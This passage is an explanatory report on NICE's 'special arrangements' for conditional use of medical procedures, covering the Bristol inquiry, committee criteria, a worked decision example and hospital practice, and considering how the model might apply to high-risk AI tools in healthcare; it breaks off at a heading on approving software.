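# NICE's "special arrangements" for medical procedures and devices as a model for conditional use of high-risk AI tools

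## What "special arrangements" are and why the NHS has them

A health service often has to decide what to do about a device or operation that may help patients when the studies of it disagree. If it waits for better studies, some patients miss a treatment that would have helped them, and those studies may never arrive. If it lets every surgeon go ahead, patients may come to harm for years before anyone sees a pattern. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the UK's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, has a middle course. It can advise that doctors may use a procedure outside a trial if they inform their hospital's lead for quality and safety, tell the patient how uncertain the evidence is, and record the results.

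"Special arrangements" was NICE's term for a form of conditional use in which doctors may use a procedure or device outside a trial only while they meet stated conditions and collect evidence. Since 2024 NICE has used the wording "can be used during the evidence generation period" for the same thing, though older guidance keeps the earlier term.

### Who decides what

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the sale of medical devices, which need a UK Conformity Assessed (UKCA) mark or its European counterpart, the CE mark. According to NICE's *Interventional procedures programme manual* (2016, last revised November 2025), the UKCA mark shows that a device is fit for its intended purpose and meets legal safety requirements. The MHRA must also by law monitor serious adverse events involving devices. If it is concerned about these events, it can refer a procedure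 to NICE, which then considers assessing the procedure for the first time or updating existing guidance.

A mark does not show how well an operation with the device works compared with what surgeons already do. Independent NICE committees, made up of health professionals and people who know patients' concerns, assess the evidence on this and recommend for or against use. NICE's guidance on procedures applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

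Hospitals then decide whether to offer the procedure. Lourenco, Grant and colleagues (2010), in *Local decision-makers views' of national guidance on interventional procedures in the UK*, point out that NICE's interventional procedures guidance is not mandatory and that each NHS organisation has to put it into effect for itself. The conditions in "special arrangements" are therefore advice, and their force depends on what the hospital does with them.

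### The Bristol inquiry

The scheme grew out of a scandal at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which ran a heart surgery service for children between 1984 and 1995. By the end of that period, the service's results for babies were far worse than those of other English centres. A public inquiry under Ian Kennedy, a professor of health law, sat from October 1998 to July 2001. The summary of its *Final Report* estimates that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have died in a typical English unit. This is a statistical excess, and the panel stressed that it does not refer to any particular child's death.

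The panel found that surgeons could introduce new techniques without formally notifying anyone. No one outside the hospital was monitoring the results. The national advisory group for specialised services thought this was the job of the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons, while the college thought it was the job of the advisory group or the hospital.

Bristol's clinicians kept computerised records, met regularly to review cases, sent annual returns to a national register of heart surgery and received national figures in return. By 1990 at the latest, they had figures showing that their results were worse than those of other centres. They carried on operating, reassured by one good year that turned out to be an exception. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on recording results, because the records could have protected patients only if somebody with the power to stop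 the operations had looked at them and acted.

*Learning from Bristol*, the full report of the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry, proposed that before an untried invasive procedure is used for the first time, the clinician should have to satisfy a local research ethics committee that it is justified and in the patient's interests. The report also said that patients are always entitled to know how experimental a procedure is and how experienced the clinician is.

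The government published its response on 17 January 2002 (Hansard 2002). It gave NICE the task of scrutinising new procedures, according to a BBC News summary, and promised that patients would learn when their treatment was experimental. Part of the panel's rule remains in NICE's *About interventional procedures guidance*. Where a procedure has no guidance, NICE asks clinicians to notify it and, in the meantime, to use the procedure only in research or, exceptionally, for individually named patients. Once guidance exists, a clinician needs an ethics committee's approval only if the work counts as research.

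NICE announced the programme in February 2003. In BBC News' *NHS watchdog to monitor operations* (2003), Bruce Campbell, the surgeon who chaired its committee, spoke of reassuring patients that someone was monitoring new procedures and of getting those procedures to the patients who needed them. The opposition's health spokesman, Liam Fox, welcomed the plan provided it did not make doctors defensive or hinder new treatments. Monitoring and access are in tension, and NICE uses special arrangements to try to serve both.

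In May 2004 a health minister told Parliament that NICE's programme had been issuing guidance for only 11 months and that nobody had yet formally assessed it (Hansard, 2004). Campbell (2012), in *Notification of new procedures*, counted 1,105 notifications since 2002 and 428 pieces of guidance, 66 of them reviews of earlier ones. By mid-2026 NICE listed 614 pieces of guidance on procedures. The guidance totals cover every kind of recommendation, favourable and unfavourable.

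Notification is a weak point in the design because NICE depends heavily on other people to tell it that a procedure exists. Only clinicians are obliged to do so, although manufacturers, managers, insurers and patients sometimes do too. When notifications dipped slightly around 2012, Campbell could not tell whether surgeons were inventing fewer procedures or had forgotten to report them.

### What the committee judges

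NICE's remit for interventional procedures comes from a 2003 Department of Health circular. An interventional procedure is a diagnosis or treatment that involves cutting, puncturing or entering the body, or using ionising, electromagnetic or acoustic energy. Examples include performing an operation, passing a tube into a blood vessel and aiming a laser at the eye. To fall within the remit, a procedure must also be either new to established practice or already established but in doubt because of new information.

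The committee assesses whether the procedure works, which NICE calls efficacy, and whether it is safe enough. It does not consider cost, advise the NHS on whether to pay, or say where the procedure belongs among other treatments for the same disease. Several of the 14 NHS decision-makers whom Lourenco and colleagues interviewed in 2008 found this frustrating. Those who buy care for the NHS wanted to know whether a procedure was affordable and which patients should get it.

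The committee also judges the procedure rather than a particular brand of device. At least one device on the market must carry a UKCA or CE mark for the purpose in question, but the guidance names no product. If someone notifies NICE of "device X" for some condition, NICE renames the topic after the procedure. One piece of guidance can therefore cover several manufacturers' devices. This is convenient for hospitals, but NICE lists the use of several different devices for one procedure among the things that make safety hard to judge.

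### Trials, audits, registers and governance

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the new procedure and which receive the usual treatment or a sham. This tends to make the groups alike in every other respect, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the procedure. New procedures often have no such trial, so NICE's committee may have to rely on comparisons without randomisation, series of cases, and reports of single patients.

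In an audit, a hospital records the results of its ordinary care and reviews them against set criteria, without assigning anyone to a treatment. Suppose an audit shows that four in a hundred patients had a stroke after a procedure meant to prevent strokes. The hospital cannot tell whether the rate would have been two or eight in a hundred without the procedure, because it has no comparable group of patients who did not have it.

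A register pools such records in a database meant to hold every case of a procedure across hospitals, with its outcomes. Its size makes it good at revealing harms, including rare complications that any one hospital might see once in a decade. But because every patient in it had the procedure, even a register of ten thousand patients has no comparison group and is poor at proving benefits.

Clinical governance is the system through which a hospital is accountable for the quality and safety of its care, and it has a named lead. In June 1998 the government told the House of Commons that NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had no duty of clinical governance and that hospital doctors had no obligation to take part in national external audit. It promised to introduce both, along with NICE (Hansard, 1998). By the time the Bristol panel reported in 2001, the chief executives of trusts were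 legally responsible for monitoring and improving quality. Special arrangements depend on this system because they require surgeons to inform the clinical governance lead.

### The four recommendations and the three duties

NICE's committee can make any of four recommendations about a procedure. Each has a current name and an older one that readers will still see.

| Older name | Current wording | What it means for a clinician |
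|---|---|---|
| Standard arrangements | Can be used | The evidence is adequate, and the hospital's usual consent, audit and governance are enough |
| Special arrangements | Can be used during the evidence generation period | Use outside research is acceptable on extra conditions |
| Research only | More research is needed | Use only within formal research that an ethics committee has approved |
| Do not use | Should not be used | The procedure does not work, or its risks are unacceptable |

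NICE gives examples of the two restrictive categories. It wants more research on a treatment of the lining of the upper bowel for people with type 2 diabetes. It advises against treating acute respiratory failure with a technique that removes carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body.

Even a procedure under standard arrangements comes with consent, audit and governance, since those apply to all hospital care. Special arrangements add to them when significant doubt remains about safety or efficacy, often because the procedure is only beginning to enter NHS practice. NICE's *Draft recommendations*, a chapter from the older version of the manual, sets out three duties for the clinician:

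- inform the clinical governance lead of the trust;
- tell the patient about the uncertainties regarding safety and efficacy;
- collect further data, by audit or research.

Telling the governance lead gives someone other than the surgeon a chance to object, which was missing at Bristol. Talking with the patient lets the person who will bear the result decide whether to accept an uncertain treatment. Collecting data allows NICE to review the guidance later and, if the data are good enough, remove the conditions on the procedure.

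The definition in the current manual includes only two duties, telling the patient and collecting data. It no longer requires clinicians to notify the governance lead. In separate general advice, NICE still advises clinicians to notify the hospital committee that oversees new procedures, whichever recommendation applies. Notification therefore no longer distinguishes conditional use from routine use, and a reader who sees only the definition will not learn that NICE still advises it.

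### New words and old guidance

The current names date from 2024. Until then NICE used 33 wordings for its recommendations on medicines and health technology, and it cut them to four after consulting the people who use the guidance. For procedures in the evidence generation period, it also asked for an emphasis on informed consent, so that patients, and their families where appropriate, understand how little is known.

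The new phrase makes the purpose of the period plainer than "special arrangements" did, but it may also make an old misunderstanding more common. One decision-maker interviewed by Lourenco and colleagues described a request from a patient and a family doctor who cited guidance on a procedure as proof that NICE had approved it. NICE had only made recommendations about audit, governance and how to introduce the procedure. "Special arrangements" at least sounded like a caution, whereas a hurried reader may take a recommendation that opens with "can be used" as approval and read no further.

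In July 2025 NICE merged the programme with two others, for diagnostic tests and medical devices, into a single HealthTech programme. NICE's *Board meeting* papers list a common process among the key changes, which were meant to reduce the risk of challenges to guidance and let NICE respond to requests for evaluations. The merged programme still has two kinds of guidance. Interventional procedures guidance covers the safety and efficacy of a procedure. HealthTech guidance covers products, and for these the committee also considers cost and names brands. NICE sets a fixed period for conditional recommendations on products and then reassesses them, but it says only that conditional use of procedures lasts while more evidence is gathered.

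The new manuals apply to procedures whose assessment began after 14 July 2025. NICE gave its existing guidance new numbers in January 2026 but did not rewrite it. For example, NICE's *Update information* for number 25, one of the earliest pieces, records that it became HealthTech guidance 10 with its recommendations unchanged. Where older guidance specifies "special arrangements", the duty to inform the governance lead still applies.

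### The same question for AI

AI tools put a health service in much the same position. A program that reads scans may find cancers that doctors miss, but the studies of it may conflict, and trials take time. Most such programs fall outside the definition of an interventional procedure, because software that reads an X-ray doesn't cut the patient or emit the radiation. NICE treats them as HealthTech products, and it already allows conditional use of some through rapid evaluations called early-use assessments. High-risk AI tools, meaning systems whose errors can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, income or legal position, are harder to fit into the special arrangements model for two reasons. First, their errors can take longer to discover. A surgeon often learns within weeks whether a patient has had a complication, but a hospital whose software wrongly clears a scan may not learn of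 the error for years, if ever. Second, the tools can change suddenly. Surgeons refine an operation gradually, while a supplier can replace an AI model or change its decision threshold overnight, and results that a hospital collected on one version may not hold for the next.

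## How the committee chooses between routine use, conditional use and research only

NICE's committee has to decide how much doubt about a procedure rules out routine use, and how much rules out any use outside research. It recommends conditional use for procedures that fall between these two limits. It bases its decisions on a quick review of published studies, the opinions of a few specialists and any reports from patients.

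### From notification to guidance

After someone notifies NICE of a procedure, staff check that it falls within NICE's remit and ask specialists whether it is really new. They then write a scope, which names the procedure, the condition it treats, the existing alternatives and the outcomes that matter. Surgeons may continue using the procedure while NICE prepares guidance, but NICE asks them and their hospitals to make additional arrangements for consent, governance, audit and research. This is looser than its general advice, which limits procedures without guidance to research or to individually named patients.

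Staff then review the evidence. According to NICE's *Evidence considered by the committee*, a chapter of the procedures manual, they search a limited number of databases and typically present six to eight studies in detail, listing the other eligible studies in an appendix. They favour large studies with long follow-up and designs that limit bias, but they also look for reports of serious harm in registers and single cases, because trials are often too small to detect rare complications. They do not pool the results into one estimate. The committee therefore has to weigh the studies by judgement, and the choice of which to present in detail matters a good deal when many more are eligible.

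When there are too many studies for a quick review, or when serious harms call for complex statistics, NICE commissions an outside academic group to carry out a systematic review, which finds and appraises all the relevant research. The committee occasionally asks for one because the evidence seems contradictory. The normal timetable then no longer applies.

Professional bodies nominate specialists to fill in a questionnaire about the procedure. NICE normally waits for at least two completed questionnaires, and the doctor who notified it of the procedure usually cannot be one of the specialists. NICE asks the specialists about complications they have heard of but never seen in print, and about complications they think could happen, even if they never have. Patients' views are harder to get because NICE relies on clinicians to pass questionnaires on to people who have had the procedure. If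 none come back in time, the committee goes ahead without them.

The committee then drafts its recommendation. Since July 2025 the rest of the process has followed NICE's *Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme*, under which stakeholders have 15 working days to comment. NICE no longer accepts new evidence at this stage unless the committee asks for it or NICE agrees in writing, although it still encourages people, in its methods chapter, to point out studies it has missed. The chair can skip a second meeting if the comments would not change the recommendation. Stakeholders then have 21 days to report factual errors, and some can also complain that NICE broke its own process. They can't use this stage to dispute the interpretation of a study.

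Scoping takes about 10 weeks and the assessment between 12 and 30, with procedures usually towards the shorter end.

### The tests for each recommendation

For routine use, the committee wants evidence that is relevant, of good quality, plentiful and consistent. A new procedure must work at least as well as comparable established ones. Its benefits must appear within a suitable time, and its harms should be no more frequent or severe than theirs. The committee accepts greater harm only in exceptional circumstances, when the benefit is much larger and in proportion to the disease.

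The committee recommends conditional use when it finds significant uncertainty about efficacy or safety, or too little evidence, or a balance of risks and benefits that calls for extra safeguards. It recommends research only for a procedure that meets at least one of three descriptions:

- the procedure is still experimental;
- the uncertainty is so great that patients are better off in a controlled study under an ethics committee;
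- routine use would depend on resolving substantial uncertainties.

These tests are imprecise. NICE doesn't define the difference between "significant" uncertainty, which permits conditional use, and "substantial" uncertainty, which can rule it out. The last of the three descriptions would fit many procedures that the committee has allowed under special arrangements.

NICE is more specific about how much safety evidence it needs. A few cases may be enough for a rare disease that kills quickly, whereas a common, mild condition may require a very large number of cases if doctors fear an uncommon but serious complication. When studies disagree, the committee generally gives more weight to the higher complication rates and the more worried advisers. NICE calls this a "proportionate risk-averse approach". Even a dangerous operation can have adequate safety evidence if the committee knows how often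 it harms people and can say who should have it.

When judging efficacy, the committee prefers outcomes that patients would notice, such as survival or pain, to changes on a scan. A diagnostic test helps patients only if someone acts on the result, but most studies of tests measure only accuracy. NICE therefore also asks specialists whether the result could plausibly change treatment in a way that benefits patients. Software that reads scans can likewise be accurate without helping patients, though NICE (2025) sets different criteria for AI products.

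NICE revised the procedures manual three times in 2025 without materially changing the tests. The July and October revisions aligned it with the HealthTech programme, and the November revision removed Scotland from the nations the manual covers. Apart from the new names and the omission of the duty to tell the governance lead, the main difference from the older text is that NICE now provides an audit template where no data collection exists, instead of preparing audit criteria for each procedure with its advisers' help.

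### What the committee did in 496 recommendations

The committee's past recommendations give a better idea of where it draws the line between these categories. Carroll, Dickson and colleagues (2019), in *Decision‐making by the NICE Interventional Procedures Advisory Committee*, analysed all the procedures guidance that NICE published from 2003 to 2018. Two researchers independently recorded each recommendation, the types of study behind it and the number of patients in those studies.

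| Recommendation | Number (share) | Mean patients in the evidence | Mean without outliers | Trials with over 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard arrangements | 248 (50%) | 7,981 | 4,867 | 62% |
| Special arrangements | 185 (37%) | 3,937 | 709 | 42% |
| Research only | 55 (11%) | 2,479 | 386 | 38% |
| Do not use | 8 (2%) | 2,012 | not calculated | 25% |

The means without outliers are more informative because a few very large studies distort the means that include them. One procedure under special arrangements had evidence from 568,782 patients, and another had none.

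The number of patients in the evidence was the strongest single predictor of a standard recommendation. The odds of one were about ten times higher with 1,000 to 4,999 patients than with fewer than 100. The odds were also about two and a half times higher when the evidence included a systematic review, but that link was no longer statistically significant once Carroll and colleagues adjusted for patient numbers and other factors.

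The committee also became harder to satisfy. *VP41 NICE Interventional Procedures Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2019), a conference abstract of the same study, reports that standard recommendations fell from 63% of the total in 2003–2009 to 40% in 2014–2018. Over the same period, the share of standard recommendations based on a systematic review or a randomised trial rose from 56% to 85%, and the mean number of patients in the evidence for each rose from 2,002 to 6,098.

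Part of this may reflect a growing medical literature, since researchers now publish far more systematic reviews. The committee may also have started with well-studied procedures and moved on to newer ones. Carroll and colleagues could not check this, because the published data did not let them separate new procedures from established ones. But the year of the decision still mattered after they adjusted for patient numbers and study types. A procedure therefore seems to have needed more evidence in later years to get the same recommendation, which would have made it harder to move out of conditional use.

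Counting patients cannot show whether the studies agreed with each other or how badly patients needed the treatment. Carroll and colleagues therefore picked out three decisions that did not fit the pattern.

### Thin evidence, conflicting evidence and harm

Balloon pulmonary angioplasty widens lung arteries that old blood clots have narrowed. Without treatment, the disease often leads to heart failure and death. For NICE's *Balloon pulmonary angioplasty for chronic thromboembolic pulmonary hypertension* (2016), the committee had evidence on only 226 patients and no randomised trial. It still recommended standard arrangements for patients who could not have the usual operation to remove the clots. It recommended special arrangements for patients who could have the operation, based on the same studies.

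The evidence was limited for both groups, but patients with no other good option had more to lose by refusing the procedure, so they may reasonably accept it anyway. Patients who could have an established operation need evidence that the balloon works as well over the long term, and the only study comparing the two had 53 patients.

The second case, high-intensity focused ultrasound, also had thin evidence of efficacy, despite a large number of patients. The procedure uses heat to destroy benign breast lumps called fibroadenomas. Carroll and colleagues count a systematic review and 3,283 patients, over four times the adjusted average for special arrangements, and attribute the committee's caution to inconsistent findings across the studies. The committee's own explanation, in NICE's *High-intensity focused ultrasound for symptomatic breast fibroadenoma* (2017), is that the evidence on efficacy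 was "inadequate in quantity and quality". The five studies it cites on efficacy had 121 patients in total, and in one of them 5 of 12 treatments failed for technical reasons. The committee had no major safety concerns and the lumps are harmless, so it could allow conditional use at modest risk.

The evidence on stents for narrowed arteries inside the skull conflicted. It covered 2,241 patients and included a systematic review, which would normally favour a good recommendation. The review compared 36 studies of stents with 33 studies of widening the artery with a balloon alone. After a year, 12% of the stent patients had died or had a stroke, against 17% of the balloon patients. But NICE's *Endovascular stent insertion for intracranial atherosclerotic disease* (2012) also describes a randomised trial of 451 patients that compared stents with medical treatment alone. Within 30 days, 15% of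 the stent group had died or had a stroke, against 6% of the medical group. After that, the two groups had strokes at the same rate, so stents brought no later benefit to offset the early harm.

Both findings could be true, since a stent may be better than a balloon and still be worse than tablets. The studies disagreed because they compared the stent with different treatments, so another thousand case records would not have settled the matter. More cases help when evidence is thin, but working out why studies conflict usually takes a comparison designed for the purpose.

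The stents also show why harm pushes a procedure towards research only. Under conditional use, audits would have shown that about 15% of patients died or had a stroke within a month, but not that the figure would have been 6% without the stent. In a trial, researchers can see that difference and stop the trial.

The committee recommended research only rather than rejecting stents altogether. It noted that the devices and the medical treatment were still changing, and asked for research that defined which patients to treat and followed them for at least two years.

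### Approval with research or only in research

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), health economists at the University of York, studied the same choice in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*. They distinguish "approval with research", where a health service adopts a technology while research continues, from "only in research", where patients can get it only by joining a suitable study. The first corresponds roughly to conditional use and the second to NICE's "research only".

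Their method includes cost, which the procedures committee ignores, but the reasoning also works if one counts only health gained and lost. An earlier report, *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011), argues that a technology might deserve research only, or rejection, even if it were free, because it might not work or might do harm.

The method is a checklist of seven questions. Three are whether the technology looks worthwhile on present evidence, whether adopting it involves costs that can't be recovered, and whether more research seems worth doing. For conditional use, the most important question is whether the research can go ahead once the technology is approved. Often it can't, because doctors may think it unethical to withhold an approved treatment, patients may not join a trial when they can have the treatment anyway, and the manufacturer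 has little reason to pay for a trial. The other three concern uncertainties that time will resolve, the cost of the research, and what is lost by approving early.

Claxton and colleagues generally favour approval with research if the research can still be done after approval and is worth its cost. If approval would prevent the research, they weigh the benefit to current patients against the loss to future patients, whose treatment will not have been properly tested. Rare harms, long-term effects and the improvement that comes with practice may show up only in widespread use. Approval with research can then be right even for a technology that seems unlikely to be worth using, provided that the value of what doctors learn outweighs the harm done in learning it.

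Irrecoverable costs strengthen the case for waiting. A hospital that buys a scanner for a procedure cannot get all its money back if the procedure turns out to be useless. Such costs can justify a "research only" recommendation even when a trial could run alongside approval.

In 2011, Claxton and colleagues at York also wrote that NICE had no credible way to make manufacturers finish the studies they promised under approval with research, because withdrawing a treatment merely for lack of a study did not seem ethical or believable.

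Economists measure what research is worth by its value of information, which is how much more health a service can expect if it decides after the research instead of now. Research that could not change the decision has no value in this sense. The value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, is the most that any study can be worth.

*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies the checklist to a tailored graft that surgeons implant to repair complex bulges in the aorta. There were no randomised trials, and the operation is irreversible. Because few people need the graft, the value of perfect information was only about £11 million, or roughly 550 years of life in full health valued at £20,000 each. A large, long trial would have cost more than it was worth. But most of the uncertainty concerned deaths around the time of the operation, which a short trial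 or a good observational study could resolve. The analysis favoured an "only in research" recommendation.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. "Healthy years" are years of life in full health, and gains and harms are relative to usual care.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the procedure is beneficial | 0.6 |
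| *G* | Healthy years each patient gains if it is | 0.1 |
| *H* | Healthy years each patient loses if it is not | 0.1 |
| *W* | Patients treated during the wait, under conditional use | 2,000 |
| *L* | Patients who need a decision after the wait | 10,000 |
| *R* | Cost of reversal: healthy years lost in withdrawing a procedure already in use | 50 |
| *r* | Chance that the research is finished under research only | 0.9 |
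| *c* | Chance that the research is finished under conditional use | 0.9, then 0.3 |

The calculation assumes that finished research always gives the right answer. It also assumes that if nobody finishes the research, hospitals keep using procedures they have already adopted and never adopt those that NICE restricted to research. It leaves out the cost of the research and the few patients who take part in it.

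On present evidence, the procedure gives the average patient an expected gain of *m* = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*H* = 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 healthy years. Using it on all 10,000 later patients without further research would therefore yield an expected 200 healthy years. If doctors had perfect knowledge, they would use it only if it works, and the expected gain would be 600 healthy years. The value of perfect information for those patients is the difference, 400 healthy years.

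Under research only, later patients benefit if the trial finishes and the procedure works:

*L* × *r* × *pG* = 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.06 = 540 healthy years.

Under conditional use, patients also receive the procedure during the wait, and the service may later have to pay to withdraw it:

*W* × *m* + *L* × [*c* × *pG* + (1 − *c*) × *m*] − *c* × (1 − *p*) × *R*.

If conditional use does not hinder the trial, *c* is 0.9 and the total is 40 + 560 − 18 = 582 healthy years. Conditional use is then the better choice, because patients benefit during the wait and the trial still gives the service an answer. Suppose instead that patients stop volunteering because they can have the procedure anyway, and *c* falls to 0.3. The total becomes 40 + 320 − 6 = 354, and research only is better by a wide margin. With these numbers, research only becomes the better choice when the chance of finishing the research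 under conditional use drops below about 79%.

A research-only recommendation has a similar weakness, because it helps nobody unless someone runs the trial. If *c* is 0.3, research only loses its advantage once the trial's chance of completion falls below 59%. NICE says it is common to want more formal research when there is no study for patients to join, and that new studies are slow and costly to set up. Research funders monitor NICE's list of unanswered questions but don't have to fund work on them. A committee that chooses research only when no trial is in prospect may in effect be rejecting the procedure.

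A safety concern can change the better choice from conditional use to research only, even when conditional use does not hinder the trial. Suppose *c* is again 0.9, but the possible harm doubles to 0.2 healthy years per patient. The average patient now loses 0.02 healthy years, and the total for conditional use falls to 462. The total for research only stays at 540, because later patients receive the procedure only if the trial shows that it works.

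### Which inputs change for an AI tool

An AI tool that a hospital can switch off quickly may be very easy to withdraw, although withdrawal can be harder if staff have lost practice at the task or moved to other work. Switching the tool off does not help a patient whose cancer it has already missed, and it limits further harm only after someone notices the errors. These harms should be counted in the harm per patient and the number of people exposed, rather than as part of the difficulty of reversal.

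AI tools and operations differ most in that number. Surgeons have to learn a new operation, which limits how many patients can have it in the first few years, while a supplier can install software in many hospitals within weeks. Suppose that the tool reaches 20,000 people during the wait instead of 2,000, that reversal costs nothing, and that the research has only a 0.3 chance of being finished. With the original harm of 0.1, conditional use yields 720 healthy years against 540 for research only, so it is the better choice even though the research will probably not be finished. With a harm of 0.2, conditional use loses 360 healthy years.

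Wide reach therefore favours conditional use if the tool is expected to help on average, and counts heavily against it if not. In this example the average effect changes sign when the harm reaches 0.15, and early studies will rarely measure harm precisely enough to show whether a tool is above or below that figure. The average also does not show how large the loss could be. Even in the favourable case, there is a 40% chance that 20,000 people each lose a tenth of a healthy year, or 2,000 healthy years in all. A committee that gives more weight to the worse safety figures would probably not accept that risk for a small average gain.

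Wide use of an AI tool could raise or lower the chance of finishing the research. A trial of a tool that reads thousands of scans a week can recruit patients much faster than a trial of a rare operation, so it can finish sooner. But researchers also need a comparison group of hospitals or patients without the tool, and they have none once every hospital has installed it. Limiting the number of sites during the evidence period would preserve a comparison group and expose fewer people to a bad tool.

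## Local approval and patient consent

After NICE recommends a procedure for conditional use, a hospital has to decide whether to allow it, and the surgeon has to tell each patient how little is known about it.

### From the surgeon's request to the first patient

In 2017, NICE recommended special arrangements for using high-intensity focused ultrasound to treat fibroadenomas, which are harmless breast lumps. A breast surgeon who wants to offer the procedure starts by telling the trust's clinical governance lead.

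NICE's flow chart *Implementing interventional procedure guidance in the NHS* (2018) sets out what the hospital should do next. The hospital decides whether the guidance is relevant to its work and, if not, records that decision. If its surgeons already perform the procedure, a committee checks that they comply with the guidance. If they don't yet perform it, as in this example, the hospital assigns a lead clinician to apply to the committee for approval. When the committee approves, the hospital updates its own list of procedures and audits the results if the guidance requires it.

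When the programme was new, Scotland's Health Department (2004) wrote to health boards with some questions that the committee should ask, which the chart does not list. Senior doctors were to seek approval before using any procedure for the first time in their own NHS practice, so a procedure could count as new even if colleagues elsewhere had done it for years. If NICE had issued guidance, the committee was to check that the proposed use complied with it. If NICE had not, the committee was to approve the procedure only if the clinician had met an outside body's training standards, patients would learn of the procedure's uncertain status, and the committee could use the audit results to review whether to continue.

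The letter made an exception for emergencies. A doctor could use a new procedure without approval if a patient was in serious danger and had no other option, but had to inform the committee within 72 hours.

NICE assumes that consultants are trained for procedures within their specialty and mentions training only when someone has raised a particular problem, though it acknowledges that devices delivering ultrasound or laser energy may require special knowledge. Its committee cannot set a minimum number of cases for a surgeon or hospital, because that is the job of the bodies that buy care. It can specify the kind of training only if published standards or recognised courses exist. A very new procedure may have neither, so the hospital has to decide for itself whether, say, a few days with an experienced colleague is enough.

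The surgeon can then begin seeing patients. NICE publishes information for the public on each procedure, which the surgeon can give patients before the consent discussion. For procedures without guidance, the Scottish letter said the discussion should cover the expected benefits, the possible harms, the alternatives (including no treatment), the lack of experience with the procedure, and the uncertainty about its safety and efficacy. The clinician was to record all this clearly.

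An honest account of the ultrasound treatment would include how few patients the efficacy studies covered and how often the treatment failed for technical reasons in one of them. The patient should also hear that she can leave the lump alone. A consent form that lists known complications is not enough, because a patient can understand that a treatment has a small risk of injury and still assume that doctors know it works.

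### What force the guidance has

Published accounts differ on whether a hospital must follow any of these steps. Lourenco and colleagues describe the guidance as not mandatory. *Examining the implementation of NICE guidance* (Lowson, Jenks and colleagues, 2015) says that the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which registers and inspects health services in England, can enforce it.

The second claim is based on a 2013 NICE web page. At that time the CQC used "essential standards", which its *Guidance for providers on meeting the regulations* (2015) replaced entirely from April 2015.

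The NHS in England buys care under a standard contract. NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Standard Contract Service Conditions (Full Length)* (2026) requires hospitals to comply with NICE's technology appraisals, a separate kind of guidance that takes cost into account, and to "have regard to" the rest of its guidance. Hospitals must therefore consider NICE's guidance on procedures but can depart from it. The same applies to NICE's guidance on AI products, unless NICE issues it as a technology appraisal.

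So Lourenco and colleagues' description is still right, and the CQC's power is indirect. Regulation 17 of *The Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014* (2014) requires providers to have effective systems to monitor and improve the quality and safety of care and to reduce risks to patients. CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers* says these systems must always be in place. If surgeons could start new procedures without anyone checking, an inspector could treat this as a failure of governance, whatever NICE had recommended about the procedures. The inspector would have a much weaker case against a hospital whose committee had read the guidance and recorded its reasons for departing from it.

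It is unclear how often inspectors would look for this. NICE and the CQC have mapped NICE's guidelines to the quality statements the CQC uses in its assessments. However, NICE lists no guideline that maps directly to the question of whether a service is well led, which is where a hospital's approval system would most naturally belong. The King's Fund (2025), a health policy charity, heard that some CQC staff were unsure how the CQC's assessment framework was supposed to work.

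The contract gives some force to the duty to collect data because it requires hospitals to consider and respond to recommendations from any audit, but this helps only if someone has carried out an audit.

### How hospitals behave

The broadest evidence comes from Lowson and colleagues, who surveyed all 181 acute NHS hospitals in the UK between June and September 2013 and received 135 replies, mostly from managers responsible for governance or audit. Most of these hospitals had a system for recording new guidance and ways to pursue clinicians who did not respond to it, first with a reminder and then by referring the matter to a committee or the medical director. Lowson and colleagues saw this as an improvement since a 2004 study, which found that hospitals often left guidance to individual clinicians and did not track what happened.

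In 40% of the hospitals, individual departments decided whether a piece of guidance was relevant, while 34% gave the decision to a designated person and 25% to a committee. Leaving the decision to departments is convenient because specialists know their own field, but it lets the department that wants to use a procedure decide whether a warning about it applies. The surgeons at Bristol had likewise answered to nobody outside their own service.

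The survey is less reassuring about what hospitals did after approval. Some checked compliance by asking clinicians to assess themselves, apparently without collecting any evidence. Fifty-seven comments, 45% of those on the subject, described audits, but respondents often did not mention whether anyone had carried out the planned audit or acted on it. For rare procedures, hospitals might instead ask the lead clinician for short case summaries.

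The people who ran the systems gave all these answers, which Lowson and colleagues acknowledge may describe policy rather than practice. Many respondents were also writing about NICE guidance in general. NICE funded the study, and Bruce Campbell, who chaired NICE's procedures committee, co-wrote it. The researchers found written policies online for only a quarter of hospitals, and many were out of date, although other hospitals may have had unpublished policies.

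Lourenco and colleagues' 2008 interviews are a much smaller source but give more detail. Seven of the 14 interviewees worked for care providers. Four of those providers passed all guidance on procedures to the relevant clinicians, one passed on only the cautionary guidance, and the other two seemed to have no internal system. In five of the seven, a group or committee was expected to agree the terms on which clinicians could use a procedure that had cautionary guidance.

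Some of these arrangements were stricter than anything NICE asks for. One hospital kept a database of the clinicians it had cleared to perform each procedure, and only they were supposed to perform it. Another audited the first 20 cases before making a final decision. That is a sensible way to catch a serious problem early, but 20 cases are too few to reveal much else. There is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 patients will have a complication that affects one patient in ten, but only an 18% chance if the complication affects one in a hundred.

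Other interviewees were critical. One called the handling of guidance "haphazard" and doubted that the trust was really taking it on board. Another complained that NICE puts guidance out "into a vacuum" and leaves each trust to deal with it. Hospitals also lacked codes for some procedures, so they could not count how often surgeons performed them. Five of the seven interviewees from provider organisations sat on NICE's procedures committee. A typical hospital, without such a link to the programme, may well have paid the guidance less attention.

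The patient and family doctor mistook the guidance for approval, but an interviewee from a hospital had seen people make the opposite mistake and conclude that NICE had "damned" a procedure when it had not. The same interviewee noticed that consultants had begun to quote NICE's guidance in their applications when it supported what they wanted to do. Selective quotation matters for consent as well as approval, because a surgeon who tells a patient that NICE says the procedure "can be used", but leaves out the rest of the recommendation, misleads the patient even though the quotation is accurate.

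Neither study examined patients' notes or asked patients what their surgeon had told them. The studies provide some evidence on how hospitals approve procedures but none on whether patients understood the uncertainty.

### Approving software

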